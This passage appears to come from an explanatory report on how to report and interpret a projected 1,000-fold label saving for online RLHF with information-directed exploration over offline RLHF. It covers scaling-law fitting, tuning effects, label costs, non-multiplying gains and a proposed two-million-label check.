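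Li and Yan prove a rate for their method, which compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. In a simplified problem with a fixed set of answers and no prompts, the average loss per round falls at least as fast as about T^(−1/(β+2)) after *T* rounds. For a small β, this is close to 1/√T. This power law describes the average quality of the policies during training, measured by reward minus the drift penalty, and can't be converted directly into an exponent for the win rate. Li and Yan don't give a matching rate for offline RLHF.

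None of these results predicts an exponent ratio of 2.2. The measured curves are a more direct way to test why the label savings grow. If the horizontal gap between offline RLHF and online RLHF with random pairs widens steadily up to 200,000 labels, online training causes at least some of the growth. If that gap stays constant and only the advantage of information-directed exploration widens, the growth comes from choosing which pairs to label, and it must stop by the time this selection has reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of 120.

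## How should a projected multiplier be reported and read?

The projected gain of 1,000 times depends on how steeply two curves rise, and nobody has measured either curve at the label counts in question. A reader who sees only the number can't know this. To use a multiplier, a reader needs the following:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The comparison method and how thoroughly the team tuned it | A poorly tuned method needs too many labels, which inflates the multiplier. |
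| The win rate at which the multiplier applies | The multiplier usually changes along the curves. |
| The judge, and whether it also supplied the training labels | A win rate reflects only that judge's preferences. |
| The measured range of each curve | Anything outside it is a forecast. |
| The formula and its fitted parameters | Readers can then recalculate the multiplier for their own number of labels. |
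| The number of training runs behind each point | Two runs with the same settings can end at different win rates. |
| A range of projections | Several curves can fit the same points and imply very different multipliers. |

Tuning can matter as much as the method. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the standard optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). Developers of new optimizers had often claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. But changing one setting in a widely copied recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast on a small model, and no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW.

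If better tuning let offline RLHF reach every win rate with half as many labels, the measured gain would fall from 10 to 5 and the projected gain from 1,000 to 500. If the tuning also made the offline curve steeper, the projected gain would fall much further.

The range of projections should cover more than the noise in the fit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The estimate comes mostly from extending fitted curves. The 95% confidence intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, but when the researchers changed the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They expect tuning and other choices to cause more uncertainty than the fitting.

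In that test, they kept the altered curve fixed at an amount of compute they had used. Without that constraint, the range was 17 to 2.16 million, because the altered curves no longer matched the measurements. A range is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states where the curve was fixed.

### What papers on scaling laws leave out

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, most of them about language models, and counted how many reported each kind of detail:

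| Detail | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law in numbers | 45 |
| The training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the team evaluated its models | 29 |
| How it fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or trained models | 17 |

Li and colleagues found that most of the papers they surveyed didn't report validating their scaling law in any meaningful way. They also found no consensus on how far one can extend a law and still trust it. Their survey includes Gao and colleagues' study of overoptimization, which didn't specify its fitting method, and Hilton and colleagues' video-game study, which did.

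One proposed checklist has four parts: the formula and the reasons for choosing it; the number of models, their training data and their settings; which results went into the fit; and how the team fitted and tested the curve.

Li and colleagues refitted a well-known scaling law many times to find out how much these details matter. The law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, and developers use it to divide a computing budget between the two. The researchers used their own training runs, another group's runs, and 245 runs that a third group had recovered from a published figure.

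Every choice tested changed the law. Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters greatly shifted the recommended ratio of text to parameters. Giving every model the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also changed the results dramatically. On the 245 recovered runs, a search that started from the originally published parameters ended close to them, even though a broader search found a better fit. A new fit can therefore agree with an earlier result because of where the search started.

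Some of this instability comes from the law's five adjustable parameters. Li and colleagues report that fits with fewer parameters are usually more stable, so the win-rate formula, which has two, should be less sensitive to the search for the best fit. It is still sensitive to the choice of data points and training settings.

They recommend a fixed learning rate, which seems to conflict with the case for careful tuning, because it gave more stable fits than searching for the best rate for each model. They suspect that their search was too coarse and left some models closer to their best rate than others. A team can avoid this by tuning at several model sizes, fitting a simple rule for how the best rate changes with size, and using that rule in every run. Gundlach and colleagues chose their learning rates this way, with a separate rule for each architecture. A team running a preference experiment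 could fit a similar rule for how the best rate changes with the number of labels.

### The checklist applied to the 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues answer some parts of the checklist much better than others:

| Part | What the text gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | the equation, its two parameters and its variables | the fitted values, and the reason for this formula and its ceiling of 1 |
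| Training | the policy's size, 200,000 unique prompts, the batch size, the design of all four methods | the number of runs, the tuning effort per method, learning rates, code |
| Results used | the judge, the baseline policy, 1,000 separate test prompts, the rule for choosing the final offline policy | win rates as numbers, trained models, which points went into the fit |
| Fitting and testing | the same formula for both curves | the fitting method, error ranges, any test on held-back points |

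The description of the evaluation is good, but the fit gets far less attention, even though the factor of 1,000 comes entirely from it. In the survey, 23 of the 51 papers didn't describe their curve fitting either.

Readers may be able to work out some of the missing details from the plots, as the group that recovered the 245 runs did. Two points on a plotted curve are enough to calculate its *a* and *b*, and readers could use the plotted win rates to fit a new curve with a free ceiling. But they can't tell from a plot how hard the team tried to improve offline RLHF.

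### What the saving does not include

Using 1,000 times fewer labels doesn't make training 1,000 times cheaper, because a developer also pays for computing. Suppose that an offline run with 200,000 labels needs $5,000 of computing, and that an online run reaching the same win rate with 20,000 labels needs $10,000. These computing costs are invented, but they show how much the price of a label matters:

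| Price per label | Offline RLHF, total | New method, total | Offline cost divided by new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.30 (human) | $265,000 | $36,000 | 7.4 |
| $0.015 (machine) | $8,000 | $10,300 | 0.8 |

Using a tenth as many labels cuts the cost 7.4-fold when humans do the labeling, but when machines do it, the new method costs more than the old one. Extra computing to select pairs would raise its cost further.

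In the projection, the number of labels falls 1,000-fold, but the number of answers the models generate falls only 125-fold, from four billion to 32 million. This assumes that each method generates as many answers per label as it does now. A billion human labels would also cost $1.3 billion. No developer was going to spend that much on offline RLHF, so most of the projected saving is money that nobody would have spent.

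Online training can also take longer. Offline raters can all work at once, but online raters must wait for the model to update after every 64 labels. If each batch and its update took five minutes, a million labels would take 54 days.

With an offline exponent of 0.1, a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency would halve the shortfall, not make the model 1,000 times better. A multiplier can also leave out what is most useful about a method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) attribute most of the efficiency gains in their pretraining experiment to data, but they warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little, because its main contribution wasn't necessarily efficiency.

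### Why gains don't simply multiply

An expected tenfold gain from exploration and an expected twofold gain from another technique may combine to less than a twentyfold gain, because the two techniques may save the same labels. For example, if half the labels in a dataset are predictable and each technique skips exactly that half, the gain is twofold whether a team uses one technique or both.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in pretraining by reversing four improvements in a modern transformer. The gains they measured for each change separately multiply to 3.55, but the four changes together gave only 1.33. They suggest that parts of a system are designed to work together, so replacing just one with an older version does unusual damage.

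The size of the discrepancy is uncertain. Comparing fitted curves gives a multiplier of 1.33, but comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. This difference is another reason to report how a multiplier was calculated.

Gains multiply if one measures each change on top of the previous ones at the same win rate. The total gain from information-directed exploration is therefore exactly the gain from training online times the further gain from selection. But selection might give a different gain on top of offline RLHF.

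### When the multiplier depends on scale

A gain is the same at every scale when the two methods have the same exponent and approach the same limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* gives a reason to expect equal limits in pretraining. Even with unlimited text and compute, an ideal method's loss can't fall below the unpredictability of the text itself. Offline RLHF, which learns only from the starting model's answers, has no similar guarantee.

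A single number is not enough to describe a gain that changes with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that one test is enough to measure a constant gain, but a changing gain needs tests at many scales. Gains can grow or shrink with scale. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the best optimizers' advantage shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

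The choice of baseline can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text, trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of about 2 when measured against ordinary transformers. The gain over LSTMs grows because the LSTM curve is flatter, so LSTMs fall further behind as compute increases.

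The same thing could happen with preference learning. If the published curves are right, a team that kept using information-directed exploration unchanged would report a 10x gain with 20,000 labels, 150x with 200,000 and 1,000x with a million. Someone who plotted those gains by year might think the method had improved repeatedly.

A fixed reference helps, but the resulting ratios can be misread. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* compares two methods by the ratio of the amounts of data the reference method would need to match each one. Suppose the reference is offline RLHF and, with 20,000 labels each, method A matches 200,000 offline labels and method B matches 80,000. The ratio is 2.5, but it counts offline labels, which neither method uses. If B's exponent is twice that of offline RLHF, B could match A's result with only 1.6 times as many labels of its own.

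### What forecasters can use

A forecast of data efficiency has to start with the number of labels developers are likely to collect. At $1.30 each, a $500,000 contract buys about 385,000 human labels. At that scale, the published figures imply a gain of about 320-fold, while a constant gain would still be 10-fold. The 1,000-fold figure applies only to a developer with at least a million labels.

Scale matters a lot in pretraining too. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, Forethought estimates an efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 of 21,400 times if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155 times if compute stays at 10^18 operations. A forecaster who applied the larger figure to small training runs would overestimate the gain by a factor of more than 100.

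Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates of how fast pretraining becomes more efficient, with error bars that run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. It criticizes Gundlach and colleagues for extending their results about five factors of ten beyond their experiments. The offline RLHF curve extends 3.7 factors of ten beyond its data, which is less extreme but still far. The post also estimates the current rate across all training, with a best guess of about 10 times a year and an 80% range of 2 to 50. A best guess with a range suits a projected multiplier well, because it shows readers how confident the forecaster is.

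Applying the result to another model adds uncertainty. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and concluded that scaling laws don't always carry over to other architectures and training strategies. A forecaster should widen the range for a policy much larger than the nine-billion-parameter one in the experiment.

### A model report

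A short account of the Google DeepMind result could read:

In a simulation where the same reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000, a gain of more than 10 times. Both methods tuned the same nine-billion-parameter model, with settings chosen by trial and error. Extending a fitted power law for each method gives a projected gain of about 1,000 times at a million labels, meaning offline RLHF would need about a billion labels to match information-directed exploration with a million. This projection extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data and assumes that its win rate keeps approaching 100% at the fitted rate. An error of 20% in the offline exponent would put the gain anywhere from about 240 to 8,400 times. If offline RLHF levels off below the win rate it has to match,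 the multiplier is undefined because no number of labels would be enough.

The range in the last sentence shows how sensitive the projection is to one parameter. It isn't a confidence interval, which would require the underlying measurements. If there is room for only one number, it should be the measured gain of 10.

### A check with two million labels

One offline run with two million simulated labels, ten times as many as before, could show whether the gain is still growing. According to the published figures, information-directed exploration should match that run with about 58,000 labels, a 35-fold gain. If the gain stays tenfold, exploration would need 200,000 labels. The team has already measured information-directed exploration up to 200,000 labels, so this test wouldn't require a new online run.

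The two outcomes should be easy to tell apart. Suppose offline RLHF has an exponent of 0.1 and a win rate of 0.75 with 200,000 labels. The fitted curve then predicts a win rate of 0.80 for the new run, while a constant gain of 10 would require 0.85. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error would be at most about 0.013, well below the 0.05 difference.

Testing the figure of 1,000 requires a more precise measurement. In the same example, a result of 0.81 would lower the projected gain to about 250, and 0.79 would raise it to about 15,000, if the offline curve kept its new slope from there. With 20,000 test prompts, the standard error would be below 0.003. The team would also have to repeat the run to measure how much the result varies by chance.

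Before training, the team should publish the predicted win rate with a range, the settings it will use, and the result that would count against the projection. It should also use two million different prompts if it can, because repeated labels on the existing 200,000 prompts could limit offline RLHF's performance and make the gain look larger.

The run would generate about eight million answers, ten times as many as the largest offline run so far. Human labels alone would cost $2.6 million, so it makes sense to start with the simulator. If the prediction held, 2.7 of the 3.7 tenfold steps in the offline projection would remain untested, but the measured gain would rise from 10 to about 35.
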